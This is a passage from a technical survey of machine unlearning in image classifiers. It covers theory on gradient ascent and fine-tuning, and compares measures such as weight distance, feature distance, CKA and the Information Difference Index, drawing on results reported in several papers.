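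The theorem concerns only distance from the original model. It doesn't involve the retrained model, so moving fast doesn't by itself mean moving too far, although it leaves less time to stop. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small classifier on artificial data with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain. Gradient ascent brought its predictions on the forget set close to the retrained model's within 1,200 steps, but its predictions on the retain set kept drifting away from the retrained model's. Adding a retain loss did not prevent this. Deeper networks probably move away from the original faster than the theorem suggests, since the score in the previous section's two-weight example fell at an exponentially growing rate.

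### When forgotten and retained examples overlap

Near-perpendicular data rules out the most common situation, in which the forget set resembles the retain set. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, handle overlap exactly for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They study descent on the retain set combined with ascent on the forget set, as in NegGrad+, run until it converges. For a single forgotten example, their formulas combine into

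(movement under descent–ascent) / (movement under retraining) = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρκ)

Here ρ is the weight of a forgotten example relative to a retained one. The leverage κ measures how little the retained data determine the model's output on the forgotten example, and is large if that example has features no retained example shares.

With ρ = 0 the ratio is 1, and the method is the same as retraining. Any positive ρ makes it overshoot. If forgotten and retained examples have equal weight, the model moves at least twice as far as it should, and once ρκ reaches 1 there is no solution. With one forgotten example, the model still moves in the right direction, because the same ratio applies to every output, including those on retained examples. With several, the ratio differs between directions, so the direction of the movement can also be off.

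The size of the overshoot depends on the settings. When Kurmanji and colleagues unlearned a class of 4,000 images with β set to 0.9999, ρ was about 0.0009. With that ρ, the overshoot in linear regression would be about 0.2% at a leverage of 1, about 1% at 10 and about 10% at 100. At a leverage near 1,100, there would be no solution.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, argue that overlap can make ascent worse than doing nothing. Their simplest result concerns forget sets chosen at random. A retrained model has never seen these examples, so to it they are like test examples, and

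Pr(|test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

where |F| is the size of the forget set. For 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. A method that pushes accuracy on a random forget set well below test accuracy has therefore almost certainly gone too far.

They then solve a version of logistic regression in which separate groups of examples determine separate weights. Suppose there are 900 retained and 100 forgotten examples, and one group contains 90 of the retained examples and 5 of the forgotten ones. With a penalty of 0.01, their formulas give that group's weight as 1.71 in the original model, 1.75 in the retrained one and 1.33 after descent–ascent. Retraining raises the weight slightly because the group's share of the data rises from 9.5% to 10%. Descent–ascent lowers it, so every step makes the model worse and stopping early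 can't help.

I would not put much weight on the sign, however.

This result depends on the convention that the penalty stays fixed while the average runs over fewer examples. If each example instead keeps its weight relative to the penalty, as Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail assume, retraining lowers the weight to 1.68. Descent–ascent then moves in the right direction but more than ten times too far. Most of the damage comes from giving the two averages equal weight, which makes each forgotten example count nine times as much as a retained one. With β at 0.95, the same calculation gives 1.73, close to the retrained value of 1.75.

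Further training on the retain set doesn't always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues construct a network with two weights and 14 data points in four clusters. The task is to forget two of the four points in one cluster. Retraining without them gives the same decision boundary as before, which classifies 11 of the 12 remaining points correctly. In descent–ascent with equal weights, the two forgotten points cancel the two retained points beside them, so the whole cluster stops influencing training. The network ends up with a different boundary, which classifies only 10 of the 12 correctly. Fine-tuning can't fix this because the new boundary is a local minimum.

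They also compared 100 unlearned ResNet-9 networks with 100 retrained ones on CIFAR-10. For most forget sets and settings, gradient ascent either left the predictions almost unchanged or broke the model. Some runs appeared to forget ten random images without damage, but finding them required choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the results.

### Fine-tuning a model that already fits everything

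In the penalised linear and logistic regressions above, the retain loss has a single minimum, so fine-tuning for long enough gives exactly the retrained model. This is not true of a model with enough weights to fit all its data in many different ways. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) prove in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that if the original model fits every example perfectly, and a perfect fit minimises the loss, then the gradients on the retain set and the forget set are both zero. Gradient descent, ascent or a mixture of the two on these sets therefore leaves the model unchanged, apart from any noise the method adds.

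Block and colleagues define correct unlearning as finding the simplest model that fits the retain set, for example the one with the smallest weights. A low retain loss can't be the definition because the original model already minimises that loss.

*Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) analyzes unlearning by fine-tuning in linear regression. Suppose the retained example has input (1, 0) and target 2, and the forgotten example has input (0, 1) and target 3. The smallest weights that fit both are (2, 3). Fine-tuning on the retained example leaves these weights unchanged because they already fit it, so the model still predicts 3 for the forgotten example. Retraining from scratch on the retained example gives (2, 0), which predicts 0 for the forgotten example. The paper proves that fine-tuning leaves zero error on the forget set even when the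 two sets share features.

Weight decay would eventually remove the leftover 3, since nothing in the retained data counteracts the decay. But at a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, halving it takes about 139,000 steps, or about 490 epochs on 36,000 images in batches of 128. The ten epochs that Kurmanji and colleagues used would barely reduce it.

The theorem of Block and colleagues is compatible with the result of Melamed and colleagues, who need only one ascent step on a model that also fits all its data, because the two results assume different losses. The theorem requires a loss that reaches its minimum at a perfect fit, such as squared error, where the gradients are zero. Logistic loss and cross-entropy only approach zero, so their gradients are tiny but not zero, and a large enough step can still change the model. The theorem also covers only a single update from the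 original weights. Once noise or a high learning rate has moved the model away from a perfect fit, the gradients are no longer zero.

### When retraining learns something new

In a linear model the features are simply the inputs, so a method can only give them the wrong weights. Dolgova and colleagues study a small network that can switch from one feature to another. Each input has a shortcut s and a pair of numbers, which are positive or negative versions of the same value. The signs z₁ and z₂ are random, and a fraction ε of the data is to be forgotten:

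| Group | Share of data | Label y | Shortcut s | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retained | 1 − ε | z₁z₂ | cy | √ε · (z₁, z₂) |
| Forgotten | ε | −z₁z₂ | cy | √(1 − ε) · (z₁, z₂) |

The shortcut gives away the label in both groups. The pair does too, through the XOR feature, which is whether the two signs agree, but the rule is reversed in the forgotten group. The network computes

f = a·s + ½(u·pair)² − ½(v·pair)²

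where a is the weight on the shortcut, and u and v can together represent XOR.

On the full data, the two XOR rules cancel exactly. The forgotten group has few members, but their pairs are larger, so it contributes −ε·(1 − ε) to the training signal while the retained group contributes (1 − ε)·ε. Training therefore strengthens the shortcut and leaves the XOR feature at zero. Deleting the forgotten group removes this cancellation. The shortcut then grows steadily, while XOR grows exponentially because each XOR weight changes at a rate proportional to the size of the others. As training time goes to infinity, the shortcut's strength relative to XOR falls to zero, however small ε is.

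That limit can be extremely far away. According to the formulas of Dolgova and colleagues, when ε is 0.01 and both c and the starting size of u and v are 1, XOR overtakes the shortcut after roughly 10²⁰³ units of time, where one unit is 1/(learning rate) steps. Raising ε to 0.25 reduces this to about 2,000 units. Keeping ε at 0.01 but making the shortcut much weaker, with c = 0.1, reduces it to about 500, but then the forgotten inputs are about eight times as long as the retained ones. So a tiny deletion can change which feature dominates within a realistic training run, but only if the deleted examples are unusual.

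Random relabelling, which trains the network on forget-set inputs with random labels, ends up with the wrong balance between the shortcut and XOR. The best response to random labels is an output of zero. The shortcut and XOR give opposite answers on the forgotten inputs, so the network can reach zero by strengthening XOR just enough to cancel the shortcut. Their strengths then stop changing, and the ratio of the shortcut's strength to XOR's settles at (1 − ε)/(2ε), which is 49.5 for ε = 0.01. Adding ordinary training on the retain set gives the same ratio.

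The same calculation applies to Bad Teacher if the untrained teacher assigns each class a probability of exactly 50%, because the forget loss then differs from the random-label loss only by a constant. Whenever Bad Teacher reaches its target on the forget set in this model, it therefore has the same shortcut-heavy balance.

Gradient ascent pushes in the right direction, since raising the loss on the forgotten group weakens the shortcut and strengthens the XOR rule of the retained group. But it starts slowly, as described in the previous section, and starts more slowly the longer the original model trained. Dolgova and colleagues prove that the time ascent needs to match the retrained model's balance approaches a fixed fraction of the retraining time. For c = 1 and a very small ε, their formula gives a fraction of 0.29 if u and v start at size 1 and 0.88 if they start at 0.1. The fraction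 approaches 1 as the starting weights shrink or the shortcut gets stronger. The proof assumes plain gradient steps of fixed size, and an optimiser that rescales small gradients, such as Adam, might shorten this time. Ascent also doesn't stop when it reaches the right balance.

### Equal outputs, unequal features

An unlearned network can give the same outputs as a retrained one while having different features, and Dolgova and colleagues prove that a single update to the head can then make the outputs differ. Suppose the retrained network gives a dog photograph the features (1, 0) and a truck photograph the features (0, 1), and its head weights for some class are both 2. The unlearned network gives both photographs the features (1, 0), and its head weights for that class are 2 and 0. Both networks score both photographs at 2. If one training step on the dog photograph raises the first head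 weight to 2.1 in each network, the dog's score rises to 2.1 in both. The truck's score also rises to 2.1 in the unlearned network but stays at 2 in the retrained one.

In general, a step on image i changes the scores of image j in proportion to the inner product of their features. If the two networks agree on a set of images beforehand, then

Σ_i ‖D_i‖² / (η²‖g_i‖²) = ‖Φ_r Φ_rᵀ − Φ_u Φ_uᵀ‖²

D_i is the disagreement over all the images after a step on image i, η is the learning rate and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. Φ_r and Φ_u list the retrained and unlearned features, one row per image, so the right-hand side compares all the inner products.

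Rotating the features changes no inner product, so it does not count as a difference. Doubling the activation of the fur feature and halving its head weights does count, even though both networks detect fur equally well, because the head then learns from that feature four times as fast. The proposition therefore covers more than missing or extra features. It assumes that the earlier layers stay frozen, and the disagreement is small if the images used for the update already have a loss gradient near zero. Dolgova and colleagues then tested the prediction by retraining the heads of real networks.

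### Too much, too little or the wrong features

The argument that gentle fine-tuning changes a network too little rests on the most realistic assumption, that the network already fits nearly all its training data. Image classifiers often do, which leaves gentle fine-tuning almost no error to correct. The proofs don't extend to fine-tuning at a high learning rate.

Theory supports the claim that methods using gradient ascent change a model too much, but the amount depends on the settings. Pure ascent has no stopping point, and in linear regression any ascent term makes the converged model overshoot. The overshoot can be negligible when the forget term has a tiny weight and large when it has the same weight as the retain term. Ascent that stops early can also change the model too little.

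So far, it has been proved that unlearning can produce wrong features, but not that it tends to. Dolgova and colleagues built their data so that two signals cancel exactly, and nobody knows how often real deletions come close to that. None of these theorems covers SCRUB or describes how a change passes through the successive layers of a deep network, so experiments have to determine whether the early filters of a ResNet move more than they should.

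## How change inside a layer is measured

Researchers have to compare the hidden layers of two networks to find out whether unlearning moves a ResNet's early filters further than retraining would. This is hard because a feature's position in a layer has no fixed meaning. Feature 17 may respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another that classifies just as well. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this as the lack of a natural correspondence between the hidden neurons of different networks. Only some common measures account for this, so two networks can look very different by one measure and identical by another.

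### Distance between the weights

The simplest comparison needs no images at all. Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026), in *SUPREME*, a software framework for testing unlearning methods, define the "layer-wise distance" between the unlearned and the retrained model as

√( Σ_l Σ_i (w_u^{l,i} − w_r^{l,i})² )

where w_u^{l,i} is the i-th weight of layer l in the unlearned model and w_r^{l,i} is the same weight in the retrained one. Despite the name, the formula gives one number for the whole network. The name also varies in meaning. Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use it for the distance between the unlearned and the original weights, where a small value only means that the method changed little.

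A nonzero distance between two networks' weights is hard to interpret, because very different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units together with their incoming and outgoing weights changes many weights but no predictions. A small change to the weights can also have a large effect on predictions. For example, subtracting a large enough constant from the cat score changes only one number but stops the network from predicting that class.

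Weight distance can miss large differences in how well methods forget. Andreou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to recognise 105 celebrities, then removed one person at a time with six methods. The average weight distance to the retrained model was between 31.5 and 32.3 for every method, but accuracy on new photographs of the forgotten person, which should be 0%, ranged from 0% to 89%.

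The two training runs probably ended much farther apart than unlearning moved the network. Andreou and colleagues don't give the distance between the original and retrained models. If it was 31.5, a method could move the weights by almost 7 at right angles to the direction of the retrained model and raise the distance only to 32.3.

The measure separated the methods better on a vision transformer, a different type of image network, that had been pre-trained on other images. Distances ranged from 34 for Bad Teacher to 105 for fine-tuning, which also lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on the people the model was supposed to remember. But a large distance did not always come with lower accuracy. When the task was to forget a few random photographs, the distance was 60 for fine-tuning and 33 for Bad Teacher, and both models were at least as accurate on test images as the retrained model.

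Rizwan and colleagues tested whether the size of the weight change indicates how hard a single example is to unlearn. Larger changes were associated with worse results for gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB. They found no clear relation for SalUn, which updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. They suggest that a few identifiable neurons may hold what the network learned from some hard examples, which would make the total weight change a poor guide to difficulty.

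### Why matching weights can't certify unlearning

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that a model's weights would not prove that unlearning took place, even if they exactly matched those of a model trained without the forget set.

A training step depends on a batch of examples only through their average gradient, and different batches can have almost the same average. A model's owner can therefore find every step in the training record whose batch contained the deleted example, and look for a batch without it that would have produced nearly the same step. Substituting these batches creates a forged record, which shows a possible way to reach the existing weights without the deleted example, even though the owner hasn't changed any weights. By this argument, the same weights count as both trained and not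 trained on the example.

The proof relies on the fact that average updates over large batches lie close together. If σ² is the total variance of the update from one example, the average update over b examples has an expected squared distance of σ²/b from the overall mean. Thudi and colleagues show that the probability of finding a substitute for every step approaches one as b grows. They assume that the examples come independently from the same distribution and that training has a limited length.

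They also forged individual steps for LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the weights after a forged step differed from the real ones by about 10⁻⁶. Part of this closeness may reflect how little one example in a thousand affects a step. At their learning rate of 0.01, an example whose gradient has length 1 contributes only about 10⁻⁵, and a well-fitted example contributes less.

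One could also object that ordinary random sampling would hardly ever pick the forged batches, which matters because the definition of unlearning with ε and δ compares how often retraining and unlearning produce each network. Thudi and colleagues reply that the owner could also skew the sampling until the probabilities match. This would fool an auditor who sees only models and records, but not one who can check how the owner chose the batches. They conclude that auditors should verify the procedure, not the resulting weights.

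The argument also applies to features, since equal weights produce equal features. It limits what a small distance can prove, but a large distance can still be evidence that a method changed a network wrongly, provided the distance doesn't come from a harmless rearrangement.

### Feature distance and activation distance

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning on Pre-trained Models by Residual Feature Alignment Using LoRA*, run the same images through two networks and compare the features directly:

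feature distance = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_k |x_k^a − x_k^b|

Here N is the number of images, and x_k^a is the list of features that layer k of network a computes for image x. The formula is used to measure two distances. The distance from the original model shows how far a method moved the features, and ideally equals the distance that retraining moved them. The distance from the retrained model shows how much difference remains, and should be small.

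The measure includes the distance from the original model because a retrained model may start from completely different random weights, which can change its layers a great deal. But the problem remains, because the target is still the retrained model's own distance from the original. If most of that distance comes from the new random start, an unlearning method can reach the target by scrambling the features, and a method that correctly changes very little will appear to have changed too little.

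Activation distance sounds similar but usually compares only the final class probabilities. Andreou and colleagues define it as

√( (1/N) Σ_x ‖p_r(x) − p_u(x)‖² )

where p_r(x) and p_u(x) are the retrained and unlearned models' probabilities for image x and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. It can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. Other implementations add up the absolute differences, which gives a maximum of 2. Qin and colleagues describe theirs as the ordinary distance, but some of their values for image classifiers reach 1.80, so they probably used absolute differences. Values from different papers are therefore not always comparable. Rizwan and colleagues also write of an "activation-wise distance", by which they mean a difference in activations.

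Activation distance can be small even if the hidden layers haven't changed at all, and a large distance doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning failed. For example, if one retrained network assigns all its probability to "dog" for a cat photograph and another assigns all of it to "frog", their distance on that photograph is the largest possible, although neither has ever trained on a cat. In the face experiment, Bad Teacher and random relabelling both brought ResNet-18's accuracy on the forgotten person to within 0.3 points of zero, yet their activation distances on that person's photographs were 0.49 and 0.99.

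### Three inputs and two features

Comparing features directly can mislead. Suppose a layer has two features and gives three inputs the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A second network has the same features rotated by 90 degrees, so it gives them the values (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). The absolute differences, summed over the two coordinates, are 2 for every input, so the mean is 2.

Cosine similarity compares directions instead:

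cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of features point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the example it is 0 for every input. By both measures, the two layers appear to have nothing in common.

The networks can still make identical predictions. If the first network's head has weights (3, 1) for some class, the three inputs score 3, 1 and 4. The second network produces the same scores if its head uses the rotated weights, (−1, 3).

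Centred kernel alignment allows for such rotations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed using it to compare networks. In its linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the two networks' features, with one row per image and one column per feature, after subtracting each column's average. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA can also be computed by comparing two tables, one per network, of the inner products between every pair of images. It therefore measures whether images that are alike in one network are also alike in the other, without matching individual features between the networks. Rotating a network's features doesn't change the inner products, so CKA stays the same. Doubling every feature multiplies the inner products by four, but the denominator cancels this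 factor.

| Change to the three inputs' features | Mean absolute difference | Cosines | CKA | Can a new head restore every prediction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | yes |
| Doubled | 4/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | yes |
| The two features swapped | 4/3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | yes |
| Second input given the first one's features | 2/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.32 | no |

Only the last change destroys information, because the network can no longer distinguish the first two inputs. It also has the smallest mean difference. A ReLU layer could not output the rotated features, since some are negative, but it could output the swapped ones. A new random initialization can easily produce features in a different order.

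### What CKA leaves out

CKA responds to some changes that leave the predictions intact. For example, doubling only the first feature and halving its head weight lowers CKA to 0.91. Kornblith and colleagues argue against a measure that is unaffected by every such reversible linear change. They prove that it would give the same score to any set of features that are linearly independent across the images, which is possible whenever a layer has at least as many features as there are images. A comparison of the 512 features in ResNet-18's last hidden layer on 500 images could therefore be meaningless. Feature sizes also affect how a network learns, as the example of the doubled fur feature showed.

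Centring, which subtracts the averages over the n images, also matters. Without it, the 0.32 in the table would become 0.91, because all the inputs share a positive average that makes them look alike. *RL's Razor* (2025) includes centring in the formula by multiplying the tables of inner products on both sides by H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula without centring, although one of its propositions assumes centred features.

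But because of centring, CKA on the forget set alone stays at 1 if unlearning moves all the forgotten images by the same amount in the same direction. A comparison of averages, such as the cosine between shifts that Yong and colleagues calculated, would detect this movement. So would CKA on forgotten and retained images together, because the two groups' relative positions change.

Strong features also dominate the score. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features, and the first has ten times the standard deviation of the second. Deleting the second feature completely leaves CKA at 0.99995. This is a serious limitation for sample unlearning, because what a network memorised about a few photographs might well be stored in a weak feature. *RL's Razor* also gives a variant, CKNNA, that counts only pairs of images that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both networks. It puts more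 weight on local detail, but the user must choose the number of neighbours.

Cosine similarity can also stay high when a small feature disappears. The feature vectors (10, 1) and (10, 0) have a cosine of 0.995, although the second feature is present in one and absent from the other. Cosine similarity ignores vector length too, so a method could shrink a whole feature vector almost to zero without lowering the cosine.

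### Two baselines

Judging whether a change is excessive requires comparing these numbers with the distance between the original model and the retrained one, which is the do-nothing baseline, and with the distance between two correctly retrained models.

Qin and colleagues provide enough figures to apply the do-nothing baseline to one experiment. They removed a CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 with three versions of their own method, each of which trains small additions to frozen weights. All three reduced accuracy on the forgotten training images to about 1% or less. The feature distances on retained images were:

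| Model | Distance from original | Distance from retrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, left alone | 0 | 2.32 |
| PiSSA version | 0.75 | 2.04 |
| LoRA version | 1.13 | 2.32 |
| DoRA version | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The LoRA version moved the features about half as far as retraining did, but ended exactly as far from the retrained model as the original was. The distance from the original alone would suggest too little change, without showing that the change brought the features no closer to the retrained model's. Only the PiSSA version ended closer to the retrained model than the original was. DoRA moved the features further than retraining did and ended nearly twice as far from the retrained model as the original was. Qin and colleagues prefer LoRA because it forgot the class more completely than PiSSA and disturbed the features less than DoRA.

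The second baseline compares models retrained with different random seeds, as Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Engram*. They measured agreement in accuracy by multiplying three terms, each equal to one minus the gap in accuracy on the forget, retain or test set. Two retrained models scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.985 on CIFAR-100. As in the experiment by Yong and colleagues, the CKA between retrained models was below 1.

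The baselines give a scale for an unlearned model's distance from a retrained model. If that distance is the same as between two retrained models, the unlearned model is as good as the measure can detect. If it is greater than the original model's distance from the retrained model, unlearning was worse than doing nothing. Between these two baselines, the distance alone doesn't show whether the model changed too little or too much.

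Retrained models keep some similarity to the original, so unlearning methods should not maximise dissimilarity from it. Kwon and colleagues plot CKA to the original against CKA to the retrained model and describe the ideal as high similarity to the retrained model and low similarity to the original. However, a method that makes a model less similar to the original than a retrained model is has changed it too much.

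Le and colleagues build the same preference into a score for cases where no retrained model is available:

2(1 − F)R / ((1 − F) + R)

where F is the CKA to the original on the forget set and R is the CKA to the original on the retain set. With the similarities that Yong and colleagues measured between the original and the retrained models, 0.580 and 0.916, the score is 0.58. A network with F = 0.1 and the same R would score 0.91. The formula would thus rate a network that changed far more than retraining requires above a correctly retrained one. Le and colleagues also define a version that uses the retrained model as its reference, which avoids this.

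### Sharing a starting seed

If the original and retrained models share a seed, and therefore the same initial weights, a feature that starts as a weak fur detector has some chance of becoming a fur detector in both. With different seeds, there is no reason to expect the features to match, so weight distance, feature distance and cosine similarity mostly measure that mismatch.

Sharing a seed has limited benefit. Andreou and colleagues used the same seed for each original model and its retrained counterpart, yet their ResNet-18 distances barely distinguished the methods. Removing examples changes the batches, so the two runs can diverge over a long training from scratch. Shared pre-trained weights probably keep the networks more similar, because both start with useful features. This may be why the distances were more informative for the vision transformer.

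The two baselines must also use seeds in the same way. Suppose the original and the retrained model share a seed and are 10 apart, while two retrained models with different seeds are 15 apart. The original would then appear to be within the normal range for retrained models before any unlearning. Kwon and colleagues avoid this problem with CKA by comparing the original, unlearned and retrained models across seeds in each case. This doesn't work for weight distance and feature distance, which mean little unless the models share a starting point.

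Researchers can also measure each network separately and compare only the results. Kwon and colleagues group each network's features into clusters and score from 0 to 1 how well the clusters separate forgotten images from retained ones. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model scored 0.410, fine-tuning 0.547, NegGrad+ 0.244 and gradient ascent 0.037. Methods can err in either direction, as fine-tuning left the forgotten class more distinct than retraining did and gradient ascent left it much less distinct. Linear probes and the Information Difference Index similarly measure how much a layer still reveals about the forgotten class. RULER's scores also compare forgotten with retained records. However, two networks can separate the classes equally well with different features, so equal scores don't establish that the features match.

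### Sums hide where the change happened

The weight and feature distances above both add up the changes across all layers. Suppose one method changes four layers, from first to last, by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, and another changes each by 0.5. Both totals are 2.0, but the first pattern is roughly what one would expect from deleting a class, while the second would mean the method had rewritten the early filters.

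Layers also contribute unequally to weight distance. In the usual ResNet-18 for 32-by-32-pixel images, the last of the four blocks holds about three-quarters of the 11 million weights, while the first layer has 1,728. If every weight changes by 0.01, the weight distance is about 33.2. If the first layer's weights change by 0.1 instead, the distance rises only to 33.4. A drastic change to the filters in question can therefore have little effect on weight distance.

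Feature distance can have the opposite bias. The first layer of the same network outputs 65,536 numbers per image and the last block outputs 8,192, so a sum over all of them gives the early layers more influence. Averaging within each layer removes this effect, but layers with larger activations still count for more. Qin and colleagues don't specify in their printed formula whether to add or average within a layer.

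Reporting each layer separately avoids these problems, and CKA suits this because its scale is the same for layers of any size. Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers learn similar features even when the networks train on different datasets, but late layers do not. This suggests that retraining without one class leaves the early layers much the same, so an unlearned model and a retrained one should have a high CKA there. A low CKA in an early layer would be better evidence of over-unlearning than the same value in the last hidden layer.

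| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight distance | whether two networks have identical weights; roughly how far one moved from a shared start | whether the change affects any feature or prediction |
| Feature distance from the original | how far a method moved the features | whether they moved towards the retrained model |
| Feature distance from the retrained model | whether a method beat doing nothing, if the models share a start | whether the remaining gap is too little change, too much or a harmless rearrangement |
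| Activation distance | whether the predicted probabilities agree | what happened in the hidden layers |
| Cosine similarity | whether features, or shifts in them, point the same way | how large they are; whether rotated features are equivalent |
| Linear CKA | whether images keep the same relations to one another, even across seeds | a shift common to all the images; the loss of a weak feature |

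## Similarity and probing studies that find too little change

Several studies use CKA to compare features or test what a new classifier can still extract from them. Most conclude that unlearning changes the hidden layers too little, because the last hidden layer can still separate a class from the others after the network stops predicting it. The evidence is strongest for gentle fine-tuning. Some of the same experiments found far too much change with gradient ascent and SCRUB.

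### Removing a hundred ImageNet classes

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used nine methods to remove 100 random classes from the model, and trained another ResNet-50 on only the other 900 classes for comparison. Then they used CKA to compare the features that enter the classifier. The features of all nine unlearned models were more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's.

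Kim and colleagues suspected that the methods were mostly changing the last layer, so they also ran them with only that layer trainable. The accuracies and features stayed close to those of the full versions. If the last layer is the classifier itself, the restricted version has exactly the original model's features, so the similarity in features only shows again that the full versions' features stay close to the original's. The accuracies are more informative because they show that changing the last layer is enough to pass the usual tests, so little else needs to change during training.

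The table gives some of Kim and colleagues' results. They computed its CKA scores on photographs from CUB, a dataset covering 200 bird species. Pseudo-labelling trains the network to assign each forget-set image to the retained class to which the original model gave the highest probability.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten classes | Accuracy on retained classes | CKA to the retrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
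| Original | 79.2% | 80.1% | 0.821 |
| Retrained | 0% | 76.0% | 1 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 79.5% | 0.847 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.9% | 79.5% | 0.790 |
| SCRUB | 1.1% | 67.3% | 0.638 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.4% | 0.098 |

The original model's similarity to the retrained model was 0.821, which is the baseline for doing no unlearning. Fine-tuning, SCRUB and gradient ascent all ended below it, so by this measure they made the network less like a retrained one. The description "closer to the original than to the retrained model" therefore covers the fine-tuned network, which resembled both models, as well as the gradient ascent network, which resembled neither. Kim and colleagues describe the gradient ascent result as a collapse and blame a loss with no upper limit.

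The comparison is also slightly unfair to any method that starts from the original model, because even a perfect edit would keep arbitrary features that came from the original's random seed, and a retrained network has different ones. The score of 1 in the table is the retrained model's similarity to itself, and a second retrained model would probably score lower.

Removing random ImageNet classes turned out to be a weak test, because the dataset has many similar classes that can teach the same features. The CKA between the original and the retrained model was about 0.88. Kim and colleagues therefore designed a harder one, in which they removed the 100 classes most similar to the birds in CUB. They measured how well the features could still distinguish bird species by giving each test photograph the most common label among its five nearest neighbours in feature space:

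| Model | Accuracy on bird species |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 43.4% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 37.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 34.5% |
| Retrained | 23.9% |
| SCRUB | 5.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.0% |

Some methods removed too little in this experiment and others too much. Fine-tuning and pseudo-labelling kept more of the network's ability to tell birds apart than retraining did, while SCRUB and gradient ascent destroyed nearly all of it. SCRUB's result may partly reflect its settings, which Kim and colleagues had tuned on the random classes and reused here. The SCRUB network's accuracy on retained classes fell to 3.5%, so the whole network had broken down.

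Fine-tuning changed two newer architectures, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, too little even by the simplest test. Both networks had been pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and after fine-tuning they still correctly classified 79% and 63%, respectively, of the training images they were meant to forget.

### Label information in the late layers

CKA compares whole sets of features, most of which may have nothing to do with the forgotten class. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, measure something narrower, which is how much a layer reveals about whether an image belongs to the forget set. Their Information Difference Index is

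IDI = Σ_l [I(Z_l^u; Y) − I(Z_l^r; Y)] / Σ_l [I(Z_l^o; Y) − I(Z_l^r; Y)]

Y is 1 for a forget-set image and 0 for a retained one. Z_l is the output of layer l in the unlearned (u), retrained (r) or original (o) model. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing Z_l reduces uncertainty about Y. If a tenth of the images belong to the forgotten class, the mutual information can't exceed about 0.47 bits at any layer.

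An index of 1 means that the unlearned model's layers contain as much information about the forgotten class as the original model's, and 0 means that they contain as much as a retrained model's. If the information, summed over the layers, is 0.9 bits in the original model and 0.7 bits in the retrained one, an unlearned model with 0.8 bits has an index of 0.5, and one with 0.6 bits has an index of −0.5. Jeon and colleagues call a negative index over-unlearning, because the forgotten class is harder to pick out than it would be after retraining.

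To estimate the information in a layer, they freeze the network up to that layer, replace the weights after it with random ones and train this new part to tell the forget set from the retain set. The better it learns to separate them, the higher the estimate. The original and retrained models gave nearly the same estimates in the early layers, so for ResNet-18 they compute the index from only the last two blocks.

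An earlier and longer version of the paper, by Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), explains that the method labelled gradient ascent in their results is really NegGrad+. With that correction, the indices for four of the standard methods are:

| Method | One CIFAR-10 class | One CIFAR-100 class | Five ImageNet classes | 500 images from each CIFAR-10 class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
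| NegGrad+ | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50 and the others were ResNet-18s. Most of the values are well above zero, which supports the claim that these methods leave too much information behind. But only Bad Teacher gives consistent results. Fine-tuning left two-thirds of the excess information about a CIFAR-10 class and almost none about five ImageNet classes. SCRUB removed slightly more than the excess on CIFAR-10 and left half of it on ImageNet.

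In the last column, the forget set contains images from every class, so Jeon and colleagues replace Y with the image's class and use only the forget set. The index then measures how much more information the features contain about those images' classes than a retrained model's features would.

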